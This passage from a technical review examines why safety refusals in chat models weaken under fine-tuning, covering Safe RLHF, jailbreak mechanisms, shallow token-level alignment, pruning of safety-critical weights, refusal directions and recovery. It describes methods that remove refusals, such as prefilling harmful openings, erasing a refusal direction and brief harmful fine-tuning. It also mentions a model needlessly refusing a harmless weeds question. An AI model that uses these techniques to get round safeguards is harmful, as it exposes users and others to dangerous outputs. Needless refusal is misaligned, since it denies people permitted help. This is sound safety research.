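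The model failed to separate the weeds question from harmful requests. The question's most striking word, "kill", also appears in requests the model had learned to refuse, and a general instruction set probably contains few harmless requests about killing anything. If so, the model refused needlessly because training linked "kill" to refusing and hardly any examples countered that link. Harmless prompts about killing things would supply an opposing gradient, at least until the network learned the distinction.

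Any lasting balance in a chat model is therefore most likely to involve borderline prompts, which look alike but need different replies. Such a balance does not explain the 2023 fine-tuning results well, because Qi and colleagues tested plainly harmful requests and found that fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusals.

### A multiplier that sets the balance

In some training methods the balance is explicit. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked crowdworkers to rank pairs of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The workers also labelled a reply as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. From these judgements Dai and colleagues trained a reward model, which scores helpfulness, and a cost model, which gives harmful replies positive scores and harmless replies negative ones. The language model then has to earn as much reward as it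 can while keeping its average cost below a limit:

$$\max_\theta J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le 0$$

Here $J_R$ is the average reward and $J_C$ is the average cost plus a constant $d$, which makes the limit stricter as it grows. To solve this, Dai and colleagues combine the two goals with a multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\left[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda J_C(\theta)\right]$$

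Training alternates between the weights and the multiplier. When the average cost is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises and harm counts for more. When the cost is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls. If training comes to rest with $\lambda$ above zero, then

$$\nabla J_R = \lambda \nabla J_C$$

so the pull towards helpfulness and the weighted pull away from harm are equal and opposite. Unless both happen to be zero, this is gradient balance by design.

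The one-parameter model shows how delicate such a balance can be. Let complying with a harmful prompt earn a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and let refusing earn a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. If $p$ is the probability of refusing, then $J_R = 1-p$ and $J_C = 1-2p+d$. With $d = 0.8$, the cost limit requires $p$ to be at least 0.9. Refusing more often would only lower the reward, so $p$ settles at 0.9, with $\lambda = 0.5$. The reward and the cost limit then pull on the logit in opposite directions, each with a strength of 0.09, the same as when 90% of the labels were "refuse".

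With those labels, the loss had some curvature, which kept $p$ near 0.9 when the mix changed a little. Here it has none, and at $\lambda = 0.5$ the combined objective has the same value for every $p$. If the developers froze $\lambda$ at 0.49, training would drive $p$ to 0, and at 0.51 it would drive $p$ to 1. The model stays where it is only because training constantly adjusts $\lambda$. In practice, Safe RLHF also penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains, and this restores some curvature. Later fine-tuning for helpfulness alone drops the cost term. This is the best case for the balance view, because refusals exactly at a cost limit do depend on a pull that disappears when training ends.

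But the experiment suggests that much of the model wasn't in this state. Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B through three rounds of Safe RLHF, and human judges found it both more helpful and more harmless afterwards. So at least at the start, both could improve together. As the rounds went on, the model solved most of the safety-related prompts, and from the second round Dai and colleagues had people search for new ones that it still got wrong. In the one-parameter model, both pulls are proportional to $p(1-p)$, so a prompt that the model refuses almost every time exerts very little pull in either direction. The solved prompts were probably close to saturation, and the new ones probably supplied most of the opposition. Since the limit applies to the average cost, a model can be at the limit while being saturated on most individual prompts.

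Later methods handle the trade-off differently. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* proposes a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates a reply. Fine-tuning can't remove a penalty outside the weights, but it can still change the model the penalty applies to.

### Prompts that set objectives against each other

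Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, include pretraining among the competing pressures. They argue that many jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, exploit competing objectives. A chat model learns to predict ordinary text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If a prompt asks the model to open its reply cooperatively, instruction training favours doing so. Pretraining then favours continuing, because in ordinary text a refusal rarely follows an enthusiastic start.

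Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, the leading models of the time. Their attacks worked on more than 96% of the harmful prompts, including all 32 in a set drawn from the developers' own safety testing. When they replaced the cooperative opening with a neutral greeting, GPT-4 no longer gave the harmful replies, so the opening mattered. But some of the attacks relied on a different weakness, which Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalisation and which requires no opposing pull. Safety training covers fewer kinds of input than pretraining does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual format without having learned to refuse it.

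They also argue that larger models won't solve the problem, because the conflict lies in what the models learn to optimise. Larger preference models do handle mixed data better, but Bai and colleagues' helpful and harmful conversations were mostly separate, so a better network could distinguish them. A jailbreak puts an instruction to cooperate and a harmful request into the same prompt, and the model has to prioritise one of them.

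Jailbreaks are indirect evidence for gradient balance, because they don't change the weights and often look quite unlike the prompts in safety training. A model could be saturated on every training prompt and still have conflicting tendencies on an unfamiliar one.

More recently, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, searched the weights of five Llama and Qwen models for subspaces (sets of directions) that affect safety alone. The subspaces that amplified safe behaviour also amplified useful behaviour, and prompts with different safety implications activated overlapping representations. This overlap would help explain why training on a harmless task disturbs refusals. It doesn't fit the idea that helping and refusing are two ends of one scale, since a direction that strengthened one should then have weakened the other. Perhaps the two rose together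 because the same post-training had taught both.

### Training as compression

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces the opposing pull to pretraining. It proposes that language models are elastic in two ways. Pretrained models tend to keep their original distribution of outputs (resistance), and models that have had more alignment training return towards that distribution faster when someone trains them in the opposite direction (rebound).

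The theory treats training as data compression. A good code gives likelier tokens shorter strings. The ideal length for a token with probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/8 takes three. Adding up these lengths over a dataset gives the usual training loss in different units, so a model that predicts a dataset well also compresses it well.

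Next, Ji and colleagues write every reply as a string of zeros and ones and arrange the strings in a tree. Each branch shows the probability that a reply in the dataset starts with that sequence. A model of limited size can learn only the upper layers of the tree, and a larger model can learn deeper ones. The authors assume that each model perfectly learns the layers it can reach.

The last step is to combine datasets. A model that trains on several datasets at once learns the average of their branch probabilities, weighted by size:

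$$p = \frac{\sum_i |\mathcal{D}_i|\, p_i}{\sum_i |\mathcal{D}_i|}$$

The largest dataset therefore dominates the average.

### The elasticity theorem

Let $\mathcal{D}_1$ be the pretraining data, $\mathcal{D}_2$ the much smaller alignment data, and $\mathcal{D}_3$ a still smaller fine-tuning set. Write $k = |\mathcal{D}_1|/|\mathcal{D}_2|$, which is large, and $l = |\mathcal{D}_3|/|\mathcal{D}_2|$, which is small. For each dataset, $\gamma_i$ is a compression rate, normalised so that different datasets are comparable, and Ji and colleagues read a higher value as a worse fit. They assume that the datasets are independent and that the branch probabilities follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few values are very large and most are small. The theorem is then

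$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pretraining data are a thousand times larger than the alignment data, a little fine-tuning changes the fit to the alignment data roughly a thousand times as much.

The ratio doesn't really need the tree or the Pareto distribution. Before anyone adds $\mathcal{D}_3$, joint training on the other two datasets comes to rest where their weighted gradients cancel, $k g_1 + g_2 = 0$. Any small movement of the weights changes each average loss by the product of its gradient and the movement, so

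$$\Delta L_2 = -k\,\Delta L_1$$

The elasticity theorem is thus a form of gradient balance, with pretraining on one side and alignment on the other.

The minus sign contradicts the published version, in which the fit to both datasets gets worse. That can't happen to first order at a joint resting point. If the fit to the alignment data gets worse, the fit to the pretraining data must improve, by a thousandth as much per example. Ji and colleagues' proof gets the opposite sign for the pretraining data because, in taking the limit of large $k$, it drops a term of the same order as the result. Correcting this leaves the ratio of $k$ unchanged, but it no longer follows that fine-tuning always worsens the fit to the alignment data. Whether it does depends on what the fine-tuning set contains.

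Ji and colleagues compare the result to two springs joined end to end. If we pull on them, the same force acts on both, so each spring stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness. In the analogy, the size of a dataset is the stiffness. The stretch is the change in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution is from the dataset's:

$$F \propto |\mathcal{D}_i|\,\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{\mathcal{D}_i}\right)$$

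If one spring has a stiffness of 1,000 and another a stiffness of 1, a pull that stretches the soft spring by a centimetre stretches the stiff one by a hundredth of a millimetre. On this view, further training distorts what the model learned from the alignment data long before it distorts what it learned in pretraining.

### The resistance and rebound experiments

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues asked whether it is easier to move a model back towards its pretrained state than away from it. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on one of three datasets and saved three copies of each model during training. Each copy then generated replies to new prompts. In the forward test, they trained an earlier copy on a later copy's replies, and in the inverse test, they trained the later copy on the earlier copy's replies. They treated a lower training loss as a sign of an easier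 move.

The inverse direction had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons. Many of the gaps were small. On the safety dataset, BeaverTails, the inverse loss was less than 3% lower in six of nine comparisons:

| Base model, trained on BeaverTails | Copies 1 and 2, inverse / forward | Copies 2 and 3, inverse / forward | Copies 1 and 3, inverse / forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.2730 / 0.2809 | 0.2654 / 0.2691 | 0.2845 / 0.2883 |
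| Llama 2 13B | 0.2419 / 0.2439 | 0.2320 / 0.2327 | 0.2464 / 0.2606 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2097 / 0.2156 | 0.2008 / 0.2427 | 0.2277 / 0.2709 |

The results are unlikely to be due to chance, because so many comparisons point in the same direction. But training loss is an imperfect measure of resistance, because it also depends on how predictable the target replies are. If the earlier copies wrote more predictable text, a model would reach a lower loss on it even without any pull towards pretraining.

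For the rebound test, Ji and colleagues first trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 "positive" examples and then on 100 to 2,000 "negative" ones. In one version the examples were favourable and unfavourable film reviews, and in the other they were safe and unsafe replies from BeaverTails. They scored safety with the cost model from Safe RLHF. Models with more positive training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster under negative training and ended up worse. The decline slowed after the initial drop.

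This result is harder to dismiss. In the one-parameter model, more safety training always makes a reversal take longer, if only slightly, so some other mechanism is needed to explain how more safety training could cause a model to fall further.

Ji and colleagues also found that the early drop was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. They compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and copies of TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. A stronger pull from pretraining would produce this pattern, but so would a greater ability to learn from a few examples. Bai and colleagues cite earlier studies in which larger models learned better from fine-tuning data and were much less prone to catastrophic forgetting. A larger model might therefore lose its refusals sooner simply because it learns the unsafe replies sooner.

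Another limitation is that the negative data directly train the model to give unsafe replies, so its safety score could fall without any pull from pretraining. Training on data unrelated to safety would be a cleaner test. Ji and colleagues also reversed the order in an experiment with film reviews, training on negative examples first and positive ones second, and found the same rebound, so the effect is not limited to good behaviour or to safety.

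### Pretraining data are absent during fine-tuning

The elasticity theorem describes a model that trains on pretraining, alignment and fine-tuning data together. Real models train on them one after another, so the gradient on the pretraining text can't change the weights during fine-tuning.

A joint model would also be very hard to align. Suppose that 10% of the pretraining replies to some prompt are refusals, against 90% of the alignment replies, and that the pretraining data are a thousand times larger. The average gives a refusal probability of

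$$\frac{1000 \times 0.1 + 0.9}{1001} \approx 0.1008$$

so alignment would have raised it from 10% to 10.08%. Actual safety training works far better than this, mainly because it comes later and doesn't have to compete with the pretraining data for the same weights. The network can also learn to treat a chat differently from a web page. Both of these reasons lie outside the theorem.

The one-parameter model illustrates the same point about fine-tuning. Suppose we train its logit down to −7 with "comply" labels, then up to 2.2 with "refuse" labels. If we then switch all the labels to "comply", the logit takes 3.1 units of time to reach zero, whether the first phase used a thousand labels or a trillion. If fine-tuning has no gradient along this logit, the logit stays at 2.2. Unlike a stretched spring, which contracts when released, a network's weights stay where they are until a gradient moves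 them.

Any pull from pretraining must therefore work through the weights that pretraining left behind. The defenders of elasticity can make a reasonable case that it does. With a learning rate of $\eta$, a training step on the fine-tuning data changes the refusal margin by approximately

$$\Delta m = -\eta\, \nabla m^\top g_3$$

Pretraining shaped the weights at which both $\nabla m$ and $g_3$ are measured. It may have left the network in a region where gradients from many datasets tend to lower the margin. That would look like a pull towards pretraining even though no pretraining text is present.

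They can also point out that fine-tuning data often resemble pretraining data. Alpaca and Dolly consist largely of direct answers, as does much of the web, so their gradients may partly align with the gradient on the pretraining text and act as a substitute for it. If so, the damage should depend on the subject of the data, and Seth and colleagues found that it does when they compared mathematics with Dolly. But this defence weakens the theory, because the size of the pretraining set would then matter much less than the content of the new data.

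The rebound experiments are a third defence of this view, because Ji and colleagues trained the models in sequential stages, as in real training. Their results need an explanation whatever the theorem's flaws. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives a rebound force that depends on the model's current distribution of outputs, and so requires no pretraining data.

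### A direction back towards the earlier model

In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026), Poppi and Lukas looked directly for a pull of this kind. They suggest that large early training phases put a model into a dominant region of its possible states, and that later alignment moves it only a short way out. Further fine-tuning then tends to carry it back.

To test it, they define a reversion direction, $v_{\text{rev}}$, from the model's training history. It points back towards a "witness", which stands in for the dominant region because they can't observe that region directly. They measure how the model's internal activations drift during fine-tuning and compute the cosine between that drift and $v_{\text{rev}}$. A cosine of 1 would mean that the model is moving straight back, and 0 would mean that it is moving at right angles to that direction.

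The cosine between the drift and $v_{\text{rev}}$ was already 0.429 (± 0.052) after a single update and rose to 0.647 (± 0.021) by step 20. Squaring the cosine gives the share of the squared drift that lies along $v_{\text{rev}}$. That share was about 18% after the first update and 42% by step 20, which is large for one direction among thousands.

Poppi and Lukas also compared the drift with random directions. In all 24 measurements, taken from several runs at different steps, the cosine was above the 99th percentile of the random values. This is a weak test because two random vectors with 4,096 entries, a common size for activations, are almost always nearly perpendicular. Only about one pair in a hundred has a cosine above 0.04. Real activations aren't spread evenly over all directions, so two unrelated changes to a network may share the few directions in which its activations vary most.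 A stricter comparison would use the drift between pairs of models with unrelated training histories.

The intervention is better evidence. When Poppi and Lukas blocked movement along $v_{\text{rev}}$ during fine-tuning, the cosine after 100 steps was −0.211 instead of 0.648, so the model drifted slightly away from its earlier state. Harmfulness was 8.5% (± 1.5) instead of 19.0% (± 4.0), with little loss on the new task. Movement along this direction therefore seems to cause more than half of the harmful behaviour in their set-up, or at least to be a step in the process that causes it. This evidence would be stronger if blocking an equally large part of the drift in another direction left harmfulness unchanged.

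Poppi and Lukas don't claim that $v_{\text{rev}}$ is the only direction that matters for safety, and other work suggests that it isn't. Yang, Zhang and colleagues drew a line in weight space from an unaligned model to an aligned one. Moving the aligned model along this line largely preserved its safety, but moving it at right angles to the line quickly damaged its safety. They describe the safe region as a narrow basin. If models lost safety only by moving back towards their unaligned state, moving at right angles should do little harm. Both findings can still be right, because Yang and colleagues measured weights while Poppi and Lukas measured activations, and a change in the weights at right angles to the line could still push the activations back towards their earlier state.

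The objection about absent data doesn't apply to the gravitational account, because the pull is a property of the trained network. But little of the balance view remains, since the pull doesn't require opposing gradients to cancel before fine-tuning begins. A model could be fully saturated on its safety data, with no data pushing it in any direction, and still drift back as soon as new training starts. The account also doesn't explain why the gradient of a harmless dataset should point backwards from the first update.

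## The view that safety is a thin layer near the output

A model that is saturated on its safety data can still lose its refusals easily if they depend on a very small part of what the network computes. Almost any disturbance to that part during fine-tuning would then be enough to remove them, even without an opposing gradient. Researchers have looked for this part in the first few tokens of a reply, a few per cent of the weights, a single direction of the activations and the last layers.

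### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with the pretrained models they came from. They paired each of the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 experiment with a harmful answer, then measured how much the two models' predictions differed (the KL divergence) at each token of the answer. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the difference was much larger at the first few tokens than later.

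Qi, Panda and colleagues also measured how strongly the opening of a reply steers the rest. The pretrained Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. When they made it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", that fell to 2.1%. Conversely, when they started Llama 2 Chat's reply with five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to give harmful content in 42.1% of cases, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens.

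The probability of a harmful reply $h$ to a prompt $x$ is a product of two factors:

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Safety training can make a harmful answer unlikely by lowering only the probability that the model starts one. Suppose the model has a 0.1% chance of starting a harmful answer and, once it has started, a 90% chance of continuing to the end. The full answer then has a probability of 0.09%. If fine-tuning raises the chance of starting to 60%, the probability of the full answer rises to 54%, although the chance of continuing hasn't changed.

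When Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat on 100 harmful examples, the loss and the gradient were largest at the first tokens. The attack success rate went from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps and 87.9% after six. (As in the one-parameter model, such large gradients would appear with or without a hidden balance.)

They then tested whether protecting the opening would protect the refusals. Their modified training loss multiplies the gradient of each training token $y_t$ by

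$$w_t = 2\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{p_{\text{before}}(y_t)}{p_{\text{now}}(y_t)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the two probabilities come from the model before fine-tuning and the model now. Once a token has become ten times as likely as it was, $\beta_t = 2$ cuts its gradient to 2% of the normal size, while $\beta_t = 0.1$ leaves 89%. They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all the others. After training on summaries of dialogues, a harmless task, Llama 2 Chat's attack success rate was 3.2% with the constraint and 23.4% without it, and its summaries were nearly as good. With the 100 harmful examples the rates were 4.6% and 88.9%.

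This is good evidence that fine-tuning damages safety through the opening tokens. But Gemma's results show that a shallow change alone doesn't make a model fragile. Its safety training was also concentrated in the opening tokens, yet ordinary fine-tuning on three harmless datasets raised its attack success rate from 1.8% to at most 2.9%.

### Why safety training mostly changes the opening

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, attribute the concentration to saturation, without appealing to opposing data. A pretrained model has already learned from ordinary text how to continue a refusal once it has begun, so it gives the later tokens of a training refusal a high probability, and their gradients are small. Training therefore mainly changes the model's predictions for the tokens that start the refusal.

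Their theorem assumes that the pretrained model is almost certain of the later tokens. In their measurements on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5. At that probability, the gradient on a token's score is still half its maximum, so training should also change the model's predictions for later tokens, and the real effect is weaker than the theorem implies.

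Bach, Nguyen and colleagues give a different reason in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (2026). They argue that early tokens receive stronger gradients because they depend on less context and influence every later prediction, so safety training is left incomplete at later positions. They define the size of the gradient at each position, but their evidence for it is indirect. The KL divergence between the safety-trained and pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 1.8 at the start of a reply to about 0.5 some twenty tokens in. They also counted "base-favoured" tokens, which the pretrained model rates as more probable than the safety-trained model does. These counts were higher for harmful contexts than for harmless ones, but they also fell with position, from about 45 to 35. Because the counts fell along with the divergence, they probably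 measure how much the two models differ, and are a poor sign of unfinished training.

Their intervention is more informative. While the model generated a reply, they lowered the score of each base-favoured token in proportion to how strongly the pretrained model preferred it. Attacks that supply the first four tokens of a harmful answer then succeeded 0.2% of the time, down from 47.5%. The method only amplifies existing differences between the two models, so safety training must have left some tendency to refuse at later positions, though too weak to prevail on its own.

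### A few per cent of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights that refusals depend on. They scored each weight $W_{ij}$ in Llama 2 Chat by

$$I_{ij} = \left|W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They calculated one score on refusals and another on ordinary instructions, and picked weights that ranked high on the first but not on the second. Setting fewer than 3% of the weights to zero raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally.

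The 3% figure is small partly because it leaves out weights that also matter for ordinary instructions. Removing the weights with the highest refusal scores without this exclusion cut accuracy to about 35%. Many of the weights that matter for refusing therefore also matter for the model's other abilities, which is consistent with the overlapping subspaces that Ponkshe and colleagues found.

If benign fine-tuning weakens refusals by changing these weights, freezing them should limit the damage. Wei, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat on Alpaca while holding the highest-ranked safety weights fixed. With ten examples, freezing 67% of the weights reduced the attack success rate from 53% to 23%, but with 100 examples the rate fell only from 94% to 89%. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism. Fine-tuning can therefore remove refusals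 without changing the few weights whose deletion is enough to remove them.

### A single direction, and a change that mostly affects unsafe prompts

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked at activations rather than weights in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, they found one direction that controls refusal. Erasing it from the activations stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

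Later work found more than one such direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. Five dimensions is still very thin in a space of several thousand. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, and typical cosines between them were only 0.4 to 0.6. But steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. This steering resembles changing the parameter $b$ in the earlier two-parameter example, which raises or lowers refusals on every prompt together.

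Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied how safety training produces such a structure. They created an artificial language in which every prompt combines a task with an object. "Design" is harmless with "bicycle" and unsafe with "bomb", so neither part alone determines whether a prompt is safe. They trained small transformers on this language, gave them safety training, and examined the resulting change in the MLP weights, $\Delta W$. This change strongly affected the activations from unsafe prompts and barely affected those from safe prompts. It also made the model's output less sensitive to small changes in an unsafe prompt. Making $\Delta W$ larger after training strengthened refusals and left behaviour on safe prompts largely intact. The researchers found similar patterns in Llama 2 and Llama 3.

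This is hard to reconcile with a balance between refusal and helpfulness data. For one matrix and one token position, an example's gradient is $\delta a^\top$, where $a$ is the activation entering the matrix and $\delta$ is the error signal coming back from the output. Suppose safety training changed how the matrix responds to inputs along some direction $v$. The example can alter that response only in proportion to $v^\top a$. If $v^\top a$ is close to zero for harmless prompts, the gradient from helpfulness data barely affects the change, so the refusal data have almost nothing to balance.

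By the same reasoning, benign fine-tuning should barely change $\Delta W$. The damage would have to come from changes elsewhere in the network, which is consistent with Wei, Huang and colleagues' experiment, where freezing did not prevent the damage.

### Twenty-five steps of harmless training

Guo and colleagues locate the weak point in the last layers. They used three versions each of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct: as released, after supervised training on 256 extra safety examples, and after training on the set of about 10,000 described earlier. Training on the 256 examples was also enough to reduce the attack success rate to zero. They then trained all the weights on 100 harmless examples for five epochs in batches of 20, for a total of 25 steps.

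| Version before fine-tuning | Llama 3.1, Alpaca | Llama 3.1, Dolly | Qwen 2.5, Alpaca | Qwen 2.5, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 75.4% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 85.7% | 71.0% | 72.4% | 79.6% |
| About 10,000 extra safety examples | 59.6% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 67.8% |

The released Llama and Qwen models started at 6.2% and 7.3%. The method of safety training made little difference. A version of Llama 3.1 that Guo and colleagues trained with DPO went from 0% to 67.0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples.

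In all four columns, a small amount of extra safety training left the models worse off after fine-tuning than no extra training. This resembles the rebound that Ji and colleagues reported, but increasing the extra training from 256 examples to 10,000 reduced the damage every time, whereas a rebound that grows with safety training would have increased it.

### Curvature before and after

To find out what had changed, Guo and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix for refusals separately for each weight matrix. They used 100 harmful prompts from their safety training set, with refusals as the target answers. For comparison, they used 100 science questions from SciQ.

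Refusals were more concentrated than answers to science questions. In the baseline model, apparently the released Instruct version, the largest eigenvalue made up on average 0.491 of the sum of the 64 largest for refusals and 0.271 for science questions. In the second-to-last layer the shares were 0.718 and 0.223. Guo and colleagues conclude that refusals depend on a few directions in the weights. The choice of data could produce some of this concentration, because refusals resemble one another far more than answers to science questions do. If 100 examples all had the same gradient, a single eigenvalue would make up the whole sum.

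After the extra safety training, the largest eigenvalues for refusals were roughly a hundred times smaller in most layers. This result bears directly on gradient balance. Let $\bar g$ be the average refusal gradient for one matrix and $v$ a vector of length 1 that points along it. The square of an average can't exceed the average of the squares, so

$$|\bar g|^2 = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i v^\top g_i\right)^2 \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(v^\top g_i\right)^2 = v^\top F v \le \lambda_{\max}$$

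The largest eigenvalue therefore limits the size of the average refusal gradient, and a hundredfold drop in the eigenvalue lowers that limit tenfold. Since squared gradients can't cancel, the drop means that the individual gradients shrank, at least along the directions where they had been largest. Similarly, in the one-parameter model, raising the probability of refusing from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the pull from a "refuse" label from 0.1 to 0.01, and its square falls a hundredfold.

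Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the largest eigenvalue for refusals 11.2-fold in one MLP matrix of the last layer, while the middle layers kept getting flatter. For science questions, the last layer's increase was only about 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues argue that refusals pass through a sharply curved route near the output, where small updates have large effects.

The increase in sharpness is hard to accept as a cause, because the model was flat when fine-tuning began and the sharpness was measured after the refusals had gone. We would expect the damage itself to increase sharpness, since a model that no longer refuses has a larger gradient on refusal examples. That doesn't explain why the middle layers kept flattening, so the location of the increase may still be informative even if its size isn't. Flatness also gave little protection. The version with 10,000 extra examples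 was about a hundred times flatter than the released Llama, and fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples still took it to 59.6%. Curvature at one point describes the effect of small movements, and 25 steps on all the weights may have moved the model well beyond the range where it applies.

### The refusal signal that survives

Guo and colleagues also tracked the refusal margin across the network's layers with a logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to its intermediate activations. This gives a score for every token after each layer, as if the network had stopped there. In the safety-trained Llama, the scores for refusal tokens on harmful prompts rose through the late layers and exceeded the scores for compliance tokens. After benign fine-tuning, the refusal scores still rose, but the compliance scores rose earlier and higher, so the margin never became positive.

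In a second experiment, they gave the fine-tuned model a harmful prompt and replaced its activation at the start of the reply with the one from the safety-trained model. Doing this after the last layer restored 96.9% of the lost margin. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because only the final output step follows the last layer, so copying the activation there nearly copies the answer. The same replacement had less effect at earlier layers, which is more informative. The fine-tuned model's later layers could evidently still turn a state from the safety-trained model towards compliance.

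Other researchers have found the same separation between recognising harm and refusing. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on harmless data. Its activations for harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly distinct, but activity along a direction associated with complying rose considerably. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that even training a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its internal representation of harmfulness.

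Two other studies of harmful training found greater changes inside the model. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a study of code generation, such training cut the probability of opening with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07 and rotated the directions associated with harmfulness by an average of 54.4 degrees. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that ten harmful examples could displace the directions that control refusal in Llama 3.1 8B. Neither result shows that harmless data have the same effect. But a model's activations can still separate two kinds of prompt after the directions between them have moved, so "the representation survives" may mean only that some usable difference remains.

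*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) pruned weights involved in producing harmful replies. After training on Dolly, an unpruned Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.300 for harmfulness, while the pruned one scored 0.036. Benign fine-tuning therefore seems to expose an ability that refusals had been hiding, as Henderson and colleagues proposed. The gap was much smaller for Qwen 2.5 32B, which scored 0.224 unpruned and 0.153 pruned.

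### Recovery with ten examples

If fine-tuning leaves most of the safety mechanism in place, repairing it should take little training. Guo and colleagues found that after training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero. After training on 5,000, 50 were enough. Starting the reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", with no further training, lowered the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model trained with 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one trained with 256.

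They take both results as signs that the model's safety representations survived. The prefix result doesn't establish this, because any model whose training text contains enough refusals will continue one. Qi, Panda and colleagues got the same effect from a pretrained Llama 2 with no safety training.

The ten examples are better evidence, but they need a comparison with a pretrained model trained on the same examples. If that model also learned to refuse, fast recovery would show only that refusing is easy to learn. It would also help to know how often the repaired models refuse harmless requests, since a few training steps on refusals alone could teach a model to refuse too much. Scores on Guo and colleagues' tests of general ability stayed mostly steady after the repair, but those tests measure knowledge and reasoning and might not detect excessive refusal.

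### What a thin layer leaves for gradient balance

The refusal gradients in Guo and colleagues' models were small, which suggests saturation, yet the models were very fragile. Refusals can therefore be fragile without a hidden balance of opposing gradients. But the small gradients were close to inevitable. The last stage of training contained only refusals, so it could settle only by fitting them, and the Fisher matrix used prompts from that same stage. Training on refusals and helpful answers together might leave larger gradients on both, especially for borderline prompts.

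The results for the released Llama don't settle the question either, even though its developers presumably did mix their data and its refusal gradients were far larger. Llama might refuse a request as firmly as GPT-4o's target answer but in different words, and its gradient on that answer could still be large. These measurements therefore can't be used in place of gradients on Llama's own training data.

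The logit lens also doesn't reveal a balance, because it shows competing activations, which don't require opposing gradients. In the two-parameter example, if $b = 0$ and $c = 5$, the refusal logit is 5 on harmful prompts and −5 on harmless ones. Both kinds of data are nearly saturated, so their gradients are small. If fine-tuning lowers $b$ to −6, the logits become −1 and −11. The model now complies with everything, but the gap between the two kinds of prompt is still 10, and restoring $b$ alone repairs the refusals. This closely matches what Guo, Zhang and their colleagues observed.

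The example doesn't explain why $b$ would fall. The model already answers harmless prompts, so they exert a pull of only 0.007 on $b$. Even if $c$ were frozen and only $b$ changed, continuous training at a learning rate of 1 would take about 22,000 units of time to bring the harmful logit down to zero. If $c$ were free to move, $c$ would rise exactly as fast as $b$ fell, and the harmful logit wouldn't change at all. Learning to comply therefore can't explain why a chat model moves so far in 25 steps on Alpaca.

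The push more likely comes from features of the new answers that the model has not yet fitted, such as their length, style and opening words. Zhang and colleagues found that the harmless examples most likely to weaken safety were open-ended questions, whose answers tended to be long.

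## The view that safety is forgotten like any other skill, through curvature

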